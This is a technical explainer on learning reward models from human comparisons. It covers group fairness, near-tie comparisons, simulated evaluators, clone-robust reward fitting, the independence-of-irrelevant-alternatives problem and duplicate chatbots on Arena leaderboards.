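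They tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. It learned from one simulated comparison per person, which followed the order of that person's ratings. A second test used six answers to the question why the sky is blue, which a language model had rated in the role of sixteen different personas. The table shows the average distortion for the group that fared worst:

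| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, people in the worst-served group would have been better off with a random coffee than with the one Nash learning chose. Learning from everyone raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. The new method did only slightly better than random choice there, and when Brodkey and colleagues made the comparisons very noisy, one version of it did slightly worse. They also chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a tenth of the data, which they left out of the test. A developer who chose less informative groups might gain less.

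Other methods adapt to individual users. Gölz and colleagues mention one that infers a user's hidden characteristics from their comparisons, and another that needs only a few examples from a new user. These methods don't need predefined groups, but they do need several answers from the same person, and pooled datasets often don't show which answers came from the same person.

Separate answers work best when each answer mainly affects the person who receives it, as with coffee. They wouldn't resolve the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A user who asks for instructions to hurt someone may prefer the harmful answer, but tailoring answers to each user's preferences leaves out the preferences of the person who gets hurt.

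## Why are similar alternatives hard to compare?

If one evaluator compares the same two alternatives many times, their answers can split as evenly as a population's. Suppose the coffee robot makes two runs at the same speed without spilling, but the cup tilts one degree further in one of them. A person who wants a level cup has a reason to prefer the run with less tilt, but they may not see the difference. If they don't see it and have to choose, they will pick each run about half the time.

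Two alternatives can also be close in value without looking alike. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) give examples of paired answers from Anthropic's dialogue data whose scores, averaged over ten reward models, were practically the same. In one, a user wants to start running, and in both answers the assistant asks what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. In another, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One answer lists several themes, and the other covers homelessness and poverty. A reader can easily tell these two answers apart but may still not know which is better.

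### What a small gap costs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better alternative wins 73% of judgements if its reward is 1 higher, but only 52.5% if its reward is 0.1 higher. A developer can ask several people and go with the majority. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the number of independent judgements has to be about

n ≈ 1.645² · P(1 − P) / (P − ½)²,

where P is the probability that one person prefers the better alternative, and 1.645 is the value below which a standard normal variable falls 95% of the time.

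| Reward gap | Share preferring the better alternative | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 42 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 108,000 |

For small gaps, n is about 10.8 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of judgements needed. Most datasets contain one judgement per pair, and for a gap of 0.1 that judgement is wrong almost half the time.

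Yet near-ties are also the most informative pairs if the noise in people's answers is the same for every pair, as the 2/π result for the Thurstone model showed. The same is true in the Bradley–Terry model, where the typical error after ten answers is 0.63 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.71 for a gap of 1. But an error of 0.63 is far too large to tell whether a gap of 0.1 is positive or negative.

### Questions that people can answer

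A program that looks for informative pairs will often choose those whose outcome it can't predict. It may give each option a 50% chance because it hasn't yet learned what the person wants, or because the person can't decide between them. The answer provides much information only in the first case.

Suppose a person has a favourite walking speed for the robot, and the program thinks 90 and 110 centimetres per second are equally likely. It can't predict whether the person will prefer a run at 90 or one at 110, but the person can, because one of the two is exactly what they want. What the program can expect to learn is the mutual information between the answer and the person's preferences:

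I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | preferences).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known. For a coin toss, both terms are one bit, so the mutual information is zero. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports that choosing questions by mutual information also makes them easier for people to answer.

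How far apart the two runs should be depends on how people's errors change with distance. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that people are unreliable both when two items are nearly identical and when they are so different that they lack a common ground for comparison. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances of the two items from the person's ideal. The probability that the person prefers the first item is

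P = Φ( (d₂² − d₁²) / (σ₀ · √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴)) ),

where σ₀ sets the amount of noise and Φ can be the logistic curve. With σ₀ = 0.5, the walking-speed example gives these figures:

| Speeds compared (cm/s) | Chance that the person picks the speed closer to their ideal | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 98 and 102 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 90 and 110 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 50 and 150 | 73% | 0.16 bits |

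The program can't predict the answer to any of the three questions, but it learns almost three times as much from the middle one. If the noise were the same at every distance, this kind of model would favour 50 and 150, because the gap in value between the runs would be largest there.

### Clips that look identical

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed. This rule should favour questions that the person can answer and the program can't. If half the models predict a 12% chance that the person will prefer the first alternative and the others predict 88%, the answer will show which half is wrong. If all of them predict 50%, they agree, and the rule doesn't select the pair.

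However, *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) shows how the rule can still favour near-ties. The paper assumes every reward model estimates each segment's return with an independent error of the same size. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the models' predictions vary by about 25 percentage points when the true returns are equal, 19 points when they differ by 2, and 11 points when they differ by 4. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest when the returns are equal, so the same error changes the prediction most there.

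This proof is about segments of equal value, which needn't look alike. It doesn't apply to two identical clips, because every reward model would give both the same return and predict 50%. But a neural network can react to small changes in a robot's joints that a person would hardly notice, and different networks may react differently.

When Hejna and Sadigh (2022) replaced simulated evaluators with people in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, the pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical to the human evaluators. Earlier studies had mostly used programs, which can distinguish two returns that differ in the third decimal place. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip difficult pairs, added more randomly chosen ones, and pre-trained the reward model on other tasks. The robot arm then interacted with objects sooner, which probably made its behaviour easier to tell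 apart.

Two later experiments measured how well people judge similar clips. In the S-EPOA study, the researchers themselves watched 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and judged 60 pairs for each size of difference in return. Their answers agreed with the true reward less often as the difference shrank. They knew the tasks, so other people might do worse.

*DAPPER* (2025) gave people a target behaviour, so that every pair had a correct answer. Among the most similar pairs, people called about 60% indistinguishable. That share fell as the behaviours moved apart, and beyond a distance of 0.4 on the study's scale every participant could tell all the pairs apart. When people did give an answer, it was right more than 80% of the time at every distance. If they had been forced to guess on the other 60%, accuracy for the most similar pairs would have been only a little above 60%:

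0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.62.

People therefore have a fairly good idea of when they can't tell, and a developer can use this.

### Skipping, calling it equal, or guessing

An evaluator who can't tell two clips apart can skip the pair, call the clips equal or guess. Skipping wastes the person's time but normally does no other harm. An "equal" answer counts as half a win for each clip, which pulls the fitted gap between them towards zero. Guesses have the same effect on average, because each clip wins half the time. But each guess pushes the fit in an arbitrary direction, and when each pair gets only one answer, only answers about similar pairs can cancel that out.

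Guesses also distort preference strength. Liu and colleagues use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. For a reward gap g, the answers have the probabilities

P(first better) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−g)),

P(second better) = 1 / (1 + θe^g),

and the rest of the probability goes to "equal". At θ = 1 nobody calls two alternatives equal, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. A higher θ makes "equal" more likely.

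Suppose people toss a coin whenever they would have said "equal", and a developer fits the ordinary model to their forced choices. Liu and colleagues prove that the fitted gap is then

ĝ = g + ln[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g)) ].

The added term always has the opposite sign to g, so the fit underestimates how strong the preference is. With θ = 4, people call two alternatives of equal value "equal" 60% of the time, about the same share as for the most similar pairs in the DAPPER experiment. The results are as follows:

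| True gap | "First better" | "Equal" | "Second better" | First chosen when forced | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.6% | 59.9% | 18.4% | 51.6% | 0.064 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 51.1% | 8.4% | 66.0% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 97.4% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 98.6% | 4.26 |

For very small gaps, the fitted gap is too small by a share T², where T is how often people call equally good alternatives "equal". With T = 60%, it shrinks by 36%. Shrinking every gap by the same share would only change the unit of reward, but large gaps shrink by a smaller share, so a gap of 5 looks 6.4 times as large as a gap of 1. A system that trades many small improvements against one large one would therefore give the small ones too little weight.

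Forcing people to choose also makes their answers less informative. In this example, when two alternatives are nearly tied, 60% of the answers are random, and the developer can't tell which ones. The answers contain only 40% as much information about the gap as they would if people could say "equal", so the developer needs two and a half times as many to measure it equally precisely.

These results depend on the assumption that people choose at random between similar alternatives. But the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators often agreed on a preference between answers they had scored as equally helpful. People given an "equal" button may overlook a difference they would have found if they had to choose. Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties to test this, so they used language models to label the ties. Training with the extended model gave better results than training with the ordinary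 one.

### Simulated evaluators with human faults

How a simulated evaluator handles near-ties can decide which method looks best. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated evaluators for testing methods of preference-based reinforcement learning. The perfect evaluator always picks the segment with the higher true return. The others each have one peculiarity:

- One chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model.
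- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- One pays more attention to the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps get about 65% of the weight.
- One skips a pair if both segments have a low return.
- One calls two segments equal if their returns are close.

The last two use a threshold equal to 10% of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a segment, so the threshold rises as the robot improves. If the robot earns 500 points in 1,000 steps, it averages 25 points per 50-step segment, and the evaluator calls two segments equal if they differ by less than 2.5 points. Once the robot earns 1,000 points in the same number of steps, the threshold is 5.

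The two training methods that Lee and colleagues tested performed fairly well when the evaluator skipped pairs or labelled them equal, but often did poorly when the labels contained errors. On Quadruped, a four-legged walking robot, equal and skipped labels even led to better results than the perfect evaluator's answers. Selecting uncertain pairs for this robot produced more "equal" labels than other selection methods did, but also the best walking. Near-ties can therefore be useful when the evaluator recognises them reliably.

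In the S-EPOA study, the simulated evaluator compared segments of two trajectories and picked a winner at random if the robot had earned nearly the same reward in both trajectories. Selecting pairs on which the reward models disagreed worked badly under these conditions. With the widest threshold for a near-tie, the evaluator labelled 64% to 76% of the selected pairs at random. S-EPOA first trains the robot to perform a variety of skills, without any reward for the task. It then looks for pairs that the reward models are uncertain about and that come from skills with different estimated returns. This raised the share of distinguishable pairs from 24% to 46% for a two-legged walker, but only from 25% to 29% for a running quadruped.

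### Learning which pairs are clear

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later method from some of the same researchers, learns from people's skips which pairs they will find clear. The method is offline, meaning that the robot learns from a fixed collection of recordings. It trains a neural network to turn each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers which can be pictured as a point on a map. If the training works, clips that people can easily tell apart lie far from each other.

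The network learns from two losses. The ambiguity loss is

L_amb = average distance in skipped pairs − average distance in answered pairs.

Minimising it moves the clips in skipped pairs closer together and those in answered pairs further apart. But this loss doesn't depend on which clip won, and on its own it can collapse all the ambiguous clips into a single point. The quadrilateral loss adds the missing information. It takes two answered pairs, with winners w and w′ and losers l and l′, and minimises the average of

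d(w, w′) + d(l, l′) − d(w, l′) − d(w′, l),

where d is the distance on the map. This brings winners closer to winners and losers closer to losers. In the cup example, a clip with a small spill wins against a dropped cup but loses to a perfect run, so it ends up somewhere between them. The loss also makes good use of a few answers, since 100 answered pairs can be combined in 4,950 ways.

The program chooses new questions based partly on how often people could answer earlier pairs at each distance. Suppose they could answer 80% of pairs at a long distance, 60% at a medium one and 40% at a short one. CLARIFY's formula gives these distances weights of about 70, 25 and 5, so it mostly keeps pairs at a long distance but still includes some of the others. From these, it selects the pairs on which the reward models disagree most.

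A simulated evaluator skipped every pair whose returns differed by less than half the average segment's return. The researchers call this threshold a "skip rate" of 0.5, but the share of pairs actually skipped depended on the method. The table shows success rates for three robot-arm tasks, with the share of pairs the evaluator could tell apart in parentheses. The plain method uses an ordinary reward model, and OPRL selects pairs by disagreement.

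| Task | Plain method | OPRL | CLARIFY | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 14.5% (47%) | 57.3% (32%) | 77.5% (76%) | 76.5% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 23.3% (37%) | 61.0% (26%) | 68.0% (69%) | 79.4% |
| Hammering | 0.1% (50%) | 14.8% (13%) | 26.8% (63%) | 72.0% |

CLARIFY did best on all three tasks, but clear pairs alone don't explain the results. OPRL had fewer answerable pairs than the plain method and still did much better. In a separate test, when the researchers selected only the pairs most likely to be clear, success fell from 77.5% to 61.3% for the dial and from 68.0% to 48.6% for sweeping. They suspect that these pairs were too similar to one another.

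The 63-percentage-point gap between CLARIFY and the plain method on the dial task is also somewhat uncertain. Another table in the paper, using the same threshold, gives the plain method 57.3% on this task and 61.0% on sweeping. These are exactly OPRL's figures in the main results, so a column may be mislabelled. If so, CLARIFY's lead over the plain method stands, but the other table compares CLARIFY with OPRL. OPRL is the more demanding comparison in any case, and CLARIFY leads it by 20 points on the dial task and by 7 on sweeping.

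In a small test with people, CLARIFY and OPRL each trained a simulated walker three times, with 100 questions per run. People could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions, and 87% of those answers were right. For OPRL, they could answer 53%, and 67% of those answers were right. CLARIFY therefore got about 55 correct and 8 wrong answers per run, and OPRL got about 36 correct and 18 wrong. The walker's average return was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. This difference is large compared with the variation between runs, although three runs are few. Both returns are far below the 830 of a walker trained on the true reward.

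### Which pair is easier?

A developer can ask people to identify near-ties. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) develop the distinguishability query in *Comparing Comparisons*, having presented the idea at a 2024 workshop. A person sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better trajectory from that pair only.

Suppose the first pair shows a perfect delivery and a dropped cup, and the second shows two deliveries with slightly different tilts. The person finds the first pair easier and prefers the perfect delivery. The program learns the direction of that preference and also that

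|R(perfect) − R(dropped)| > |R(tilt 1) − R(tilt 2)|.

The near-tie has now contributed something without the person having to decide which tilt was better. The answer also provides information about preference strength.

A query has four possible replies, so it can provide up to two bits. But the person has to watch four trajectories, and two ordinary comparisons of the same trajectories could also provide up to two bits. Any advantage would therefore come from how easy the questions are and what kind of information they produce. Feng and colleagues report faster learning on their benchmarks, especially on classical control tasks, where outcomes are uncertain and preference strength matters. They also expect the queries to reduce mental effort.

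The method assumes that the pair that is easier to tell apart differs more in value. Whitfill and Slocum's objection applies here too, since a spelling error may be easier to see than a wrong medical dose. Asking which difference matters more would avoid this problem, but that question would be harder to answer.

### Choosing among good policies

If a developer only has to choose between two clips, near-ties hardly matter. With a gap of 0.1, a single judgement is wrong 47.5% of the time, but a wrong choice loses only 0.1, so the expected loss is about 0.05. With a gap of 1, the expected loss is 0.27.

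A policy repeats its small errors, so they add up. If one policy earns 0.1 more reward than another in every two-second segment, it is 30 ahead after ten minutes. Late in training, all the policies may be good, and the developer has to choose between them based on such small differences.

Comparing each of two similar policies with a third, clearly worse one avoids the near-tie but takes many more comparisons. Suppose the third policy's clips are worth about 2 less than those of the other two. To find out with 95% reliability which of the two good policies is better, the developer would need about 10,300 such comparisons, against 1,080 direct ones. Each comparison is easier to answer but provides less information about the gap between the good policies, and the errors of two measurements add up. This calculation assumes that people can see the small difference. If they can't, no number of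 direct comparisons will show which policy is better.

A reward model can do better than this by learning general rules. If clear pairs show that people dislike spills, the model can apply that rule to smaller spills. But it can't learn from clear pairs about qualities that vary only among good policies. Pairs that contrast a dropped cup with a safe delivery, for example, don't show whether people mind a slight wobble.

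Clips or answers that look alike may differ a lot in value. Two pieces of medical advice can be identical except for the position of a decimal point in the dose. If people miss the difference and skip the pair, CLARIFY's ambiguity loss moves the two answers closer together, and the program becomes less likely to ask about them again. A developer who avoids near-ties would need another way to find these errors, such as asking an expert.

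The method that Nadagouda and colleagues proposed in 2026 compares more similar items as the program becomes more certain of the ideal. In the walking-speed example, if the program has narrowed the ideal down to 99 or 101, the best question compares those two speeds. But their formula depends only on the ratio of the distances, so it predicts that people will pick their ideal 88% of the time whether the alternative is slower by 20 centimetres per second or by 0.01. The formula has no threshold below which people stop seeing a difference, and such a threshold matters most when the policies are all good and similar.

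Longer clips can make a small difference easier to see. If a gap of 0.1 in two seconds grows to 1 in twenty seconds, people need 10 comparisons instead of 1,080, and the viewing time falls from 72 minutes to less than 7. This works only if people judge long clips as precisely as short ones. If their errors grow with the square root of the length, they need 108 comparisons and the viewing time is 72 minutes again. Showing several trajectories from each policy can also help, as it did in Hwang and colleagues' household-robot study.

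## How do near-duplicate alternatives distort what is learned?

Near-duplicates can cause trouble even when people see every difference and judge it correctly. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model fitted to their comparisons scores A 0.41 higher. The developer then adds B′, a copy of B with one clumsy sentence. Everyone prefers B to B′, and 60% of people prefer A to B′, just as they prefer A to B. The answers win these shares of their comparisons:

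| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against B′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B′ | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

If every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted rewards follow the order of these totals (the Borda count), so B overtakes A, as in the earlier example with the same win rates. B moves ahead only because it has gained an easy opponent, while everyone's opinion of A and B has stayed the same.

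B overtakes A only if people notice the clumsy sentence most of the time. B has to win more than 80% of its comparisons with B′, since 0.4 + 0.8 equals A's total of 1.2. If people can't tell B and B′ apart and choose at random, B's total is 0.9 and A stays ahead. But when the data contain three different answers, even an exact copy of one can change which comes first.

### Why the standard fit fails

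Voting theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s. Under a criterion that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, independence of clones, adding duplicates of a candidate should not change who wins, apart from which duplicate it is. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the criterion to reward models. Their *approximate clones* are alternatives so similar that every evaluator values them almost equally. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of alternatives and every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an alternative within ε of an existing one

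- changes the reward of each existing alternative by at most δ, and
- gives the newcomer a reward within δ of its neighbour's.

The definition assumes that the win rates in the data match those of the whole population, so there is no sampling error. It is stricter than Tideman's criterion because it protects all the rewards, not just the winner.

The standard fit fails this test. In the counterexample, three groups of people value three answers differently, and each person follows the Bradley–Terry model:

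| Answer | Value to 40% | Value to 30% | Value to the other 30% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.53 |
| b | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.30 |
| c | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.07 |

In the pooled data, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. If we count half a win for each answer against itself, the totals are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c, which matches the order of their average values. After the developer adds an exact copy of c, a's total rises to 2.04 and b's rises to 2.14. The fit now ranks b first, although a still has the higher average value.

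The copy of c gives a and b one more opponent each. b beats it 64% of the time, and a only 45%. Duplicating an answer therefore helps the other answers that do well against it. Someone who wants b to come first could add more versions of c to the data, without asking anyone to lie about their preferences. The same thing can happen by accident if a language model writes most of the answers and keeps producing similar ones.

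### Sharing one weight among clones

Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to alternatives with close neighbours. They represent each alternative as a point in a space of possible alternatives. Its weight w is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other alternative in the data. The program then minimises

− Σ w(x) · w(y) · p(x beats y) · log[1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))] + (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · r(x)²,

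where p is the win rate in the data and λ is the strength of the penalty on large rewards. If all the weights are equal, this is the standard fit.

Suppose the space is a unit square and the data contain three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the last corner at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other corners drop only to 0.34 and 0.24. The uneven split between the two near-duplicates does no harm, because people's answers about them are nearly the same.

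The fitted rewards now follow a weighted average of the win rates. Suppose a, b and c in the counterexample each have a weight of one third, and the copy shares c's weight. The average for a stays at 53% and the average for b at 50%, so a remains first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if everyone's rewards change only gradually with distance.

However, the weighted fit doesn't fix the opening example. With weights of one half for A and one quarter each for B and B′, the weighted win rate is 55% for A and 57.5% for B. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes people choose almost at random between two answers of nearly equal value, whereas here they always choose B over B′.

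### Romance, art and restaurants

To try the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had the language model gpt-4o-mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. They then told the same model to act as three types of annotator, each of whom really liked one topic, was mildly interested in another and was very uninterested in the third. The types made up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, with the same pattern of preferences as in the counterexample.

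One dataset contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions whose topics were drawn at random from romance, food and art. A second dataset of the same size added a fourth topic, restaurants, which is nearly a duplicate of food. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset, but art had the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the reward for each of the three original topics was roughly the same in both datasets.

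The reversal isn't surprising, since the researchers built the population to match their counterexample. The test shows that the problem can occur with neural networks and with descriptions that each appear in only one comparison, but not how often clones distort real reward models. Procaccia and colleagues note that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct categories.

The weighted fit also needs a measure of distance that reflects what people care about. The Paris test used the distance between the texts' embeddings, which another model had computed. A right and a wrong medical dose may have similar embeddings, so the program would treat the two answers as clones. Two paraphrases with very different wording could each keep a full weight. The developer also has to define the space of possible alternatives. Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube, though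 many of its points may not correspond to any text a person would write. They got similar results with other choices of space.

Their theorem also assumes many comparisons of every pair, which is unrealistic if a language model writes new answers for each question. They suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one alternative, but this again depends on the measure of similarity.

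Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, doesn't need such a measure. In the opening example it chooses A with or without B′. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation of a similar problem. A maximal lottery is voting theorists' term for a mixture of options that no other mixture beats. With two options, RLHF chose the one the majority preferred. When a third was added, RLHF switched to the other original option, while the maximal lottery stayed with the majority's choice.

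### One evaluator, many copies

If all the comparisons come from one evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry model, clones do no such harm. That person's true rewards reproduce all the win rates exactly, with or without the added copies. With enough comparisons of every pair and only a weak penalty on large rewards, the standard fit recovers these rewards however uneven the mix of answers is. The same holds for many people with identical preferences. In the counterexample, the pooled win rates form a cycle, so no single set of rewards can reproduce them. The fit can only approximate them, and adding copies of c gives the comparisons with c more influence on the approximation.

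Copies can mislead when there are too few comparisons, even if everyone agrees. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study companies that enter several copies of a chatbot on a public leaderboard in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. Each copy receives its own votes, so each gives the company another chance to come first by luck. If ten companies each enter one equally good chatbot, every company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters five copies while the others still enter one, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

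Hays and colleagues simulated this with the scores on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) from 1 January 2026, assuming that those scores were correct and that voters followed the Bradley–Terry model. Entering one extra copy raised some chatbots' best rank by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories with at most 30 votes per pair. Scores near the top are so close that the first-ranked chatbot won only 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth, so chance can move a chatbot several places. Hays and colleagues also cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which reports an experiment on the real site in which one of two identical copies ranked several places above the other, although the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlapped.

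Their remedy is to have each company rank its own chatbots. The site then lowers the score of any chatbot that scores higher than one its company ranked above it. A company with two copies has to name its favourite before it knows which will be lucky, and the other copy can't finish ahead of that favourite. The site doesn't need to know which chatbots are clones. But this rule only removes the benefit of luck, so it doesn't prevent the distortion in the counterexample, which remains even with unlimited votes.

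### The red bus and the blue bus

Developers can also show people three or more answers and ask for the best. To fit a reward model to such choices, they usually apply a rule named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce:

P(x chosen) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(y)),

where the sum runs over all the answers shown. This is the first step of the Plackett–Luce model. If we divide the probability of x by that of y, the sum cancels:

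P(x chosen) / P(y chosen) = exp(r(x) − r(y)).

The ratio doesn't depend on what else people could have chosen. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Suppose half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under Luce's rule, the car and the red bus must remain equally popular, and the two buses are equally popular too, so each option gets a third of the commuters. In reality, the drivers would presumably keep driving and the bus passengers would split between the two buses, for shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) traces the example to the economist Gérard Debreu, who in 1960 used two recordings of the same piece of music.

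Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) apply this to a language model in *RLHF and IIA*. In their example, 60% of people want one type of answer, 40% want another, and nobody cares about differences within a type. People choose among two answers of the majority's type and one of the minority's. The majority splits its choices, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The fitted reward for the minority's type is then higher by ln(40/30), or 0.29, and a language model trained on it learns to give the answers that fewer people want. If people had chosen between one answer of each type, the fitted reward for the majority's type would have been higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41.

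In this simple setting, Xu and colleagues prove that with three or more answers per question and enough data, RLHF and DPO turn almost entirely to the other type if the share of people who prefer the majority's type is below

(z − zᵏ) / (1 − zᵏ − (1 − z)ᵏ).

Here k is the number of answers shown, and z is the probability that the starting model writes an answer of the majority's type. The formula gives the average share of such answers in questions where both types appear. With two answers per question, this share is always 50%, so the majority wins. With four answers and z = 80%, it is 66%, and a majority of 60% loses. The more often the starting model writes answers of the majority's type, the more those answers split the majority's votes.

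Xu and colleagues also tested this with real text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a shorter answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, and was told to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. In that role, it chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it saw one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5.

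A reward model trained on the pairs predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. One trained on the sets of four got fewer than half right and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. This is because when three similar answers split 70% of the choices, each gets about 23%, less than the 30% for the single answer from GPT-3.5. The experiment used one question and a simulated annotator, though Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts.

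They suggest that turning such choices into pairs might help, but the result depends on how a developer makes the pairs. Suppose we record only that the chosen answer beat each of the others. In the example with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, the minority's answer then beats each majority answer in 40% of cases and loses to it in 30%. In the remaining 30%, people choose the other majority answer, so no comparison of this pair is recorded. The fitted gap is still 0.29 in favour of the minority's answer. Asking people to rank all three answers and then splitting the rankings into pairs would solve the problem, because each majority answer would beat the minority's 60% of the time.

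Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual procedure, which compares pairs and then trains for reward. But some other training methods fail even with pairs. One of them, inclusive learning, uses the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward, so that the model reflects the range of people's preferences. If 60% prefer one type, each answer of that type should become 1.5 times as likely as each answer of the other. With ten possible answers of each type, the model gives the majority's type 60% of the time, as intended. With ten of the majority's type and a hundred of the minority's, the figure is

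10 · 1.5 / (10 · 1.5 + 100) = 13%.

A long answer can be reworded in more ways than a short one, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers. DPO avoids this failure when it is trained on pairs, because it measures each answer's probability relative to that answer's probability under the starting model.

### Near-copies in 1.8 million votes

Bakshi and colleagues looked for effects of similarity in about 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. If two chatbots are nearly the same, people compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one should win more often than the two scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that weren't ties, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other chatbots.

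To measure this across all chatbots, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of winning = k · (difference in scores).

The multiplier k is 1 by definition for unrelated chatbots. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. At 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. Thurstone's model could explain this if people's impressions of two related chatbots fluctuate together, because the shared part cancels when they compare the two, which leaves less noise. If impressions of unrelated chatbots are uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.47 would produce the multiplier of 1.37.

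People also declared ties more often between related models, in 44% of votes between versions of the same chatbot compared with 35% between unrelated chatbots. If each tie counts as half a win, the multiplier for versions falls to 1.19. We can't tell from the votes whether the effect arises within each person's judgement or from differences between people, since related models may appeal to the same voters.

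Correcting for the effect moved no chatbot more than three places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more to a company that uses the scores to estimate how often its new version beats the old one. The 65% in the Llama result also suggests how much of a lead a near-copy can give in practice, and it is well short of the 80% that B needed against B′ in the opening example.

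Since Arena voters see only two answers, Bakshi and colleagues tested the red bus example with four language models as judges, which chose among two or three answers to each of 200 prompts. When the third answer came from a sibling of one of the first two models, it took votes mostly from that model. Compared with adding an unrelated answer of similar strength, this raised the log-odds of judges choosing the model without a sibling over the model with one by 0.10. In the bus example, replacing an unrelated third option with a second bus would double the odds of the car against the red bus, which raises the log-odds by 0.69. The measured effect was about a seventh of that.

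A reward model scores answers to one prompt at a time, and within single prompts the effect was weaker still. The average shift was 0.03, which could be chance, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect. In another dataset, PRISM, where people chose from several chatbot answers, the effect was clear only for two versions of Claude. Bakshi and colleagues also examined human comparisons of summaries. Pairs written by the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone. They consider it unresolved whether reward models' scores misstate the gaps between similar answers as Arena's scores do.

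## How many comparisons are needed, and what do they cost?

A near-copy also adds work, because it forms a new pair with every alternative already in the data. A hundred alternatives make 100 · 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and one more adds another hundred. But a developer rarely has to ask about every pair. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, and their preferences don't form cycles, we know without asking that they prefer A to C.

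### Sorting a hundred alternatives

Suppose first that people never make mistakes. A hundred alternatives can stand in 100! different orders, a number with 158 digits. In the worst case, each answer leaves at least half of the remaining orders possible, so the number of questions can't be guaranteed to stay below

log₂(100!) ≈ 525.

A simple method comes close to this. The program inserts the alternatives into a sorted list one at a time. It asks how each new alternative compares with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. The last alternative takes at most seven questions, and all hundred together take at most 573. A developer who only wants the best alternative needs 99 questions, because every other alternative has to lose once.

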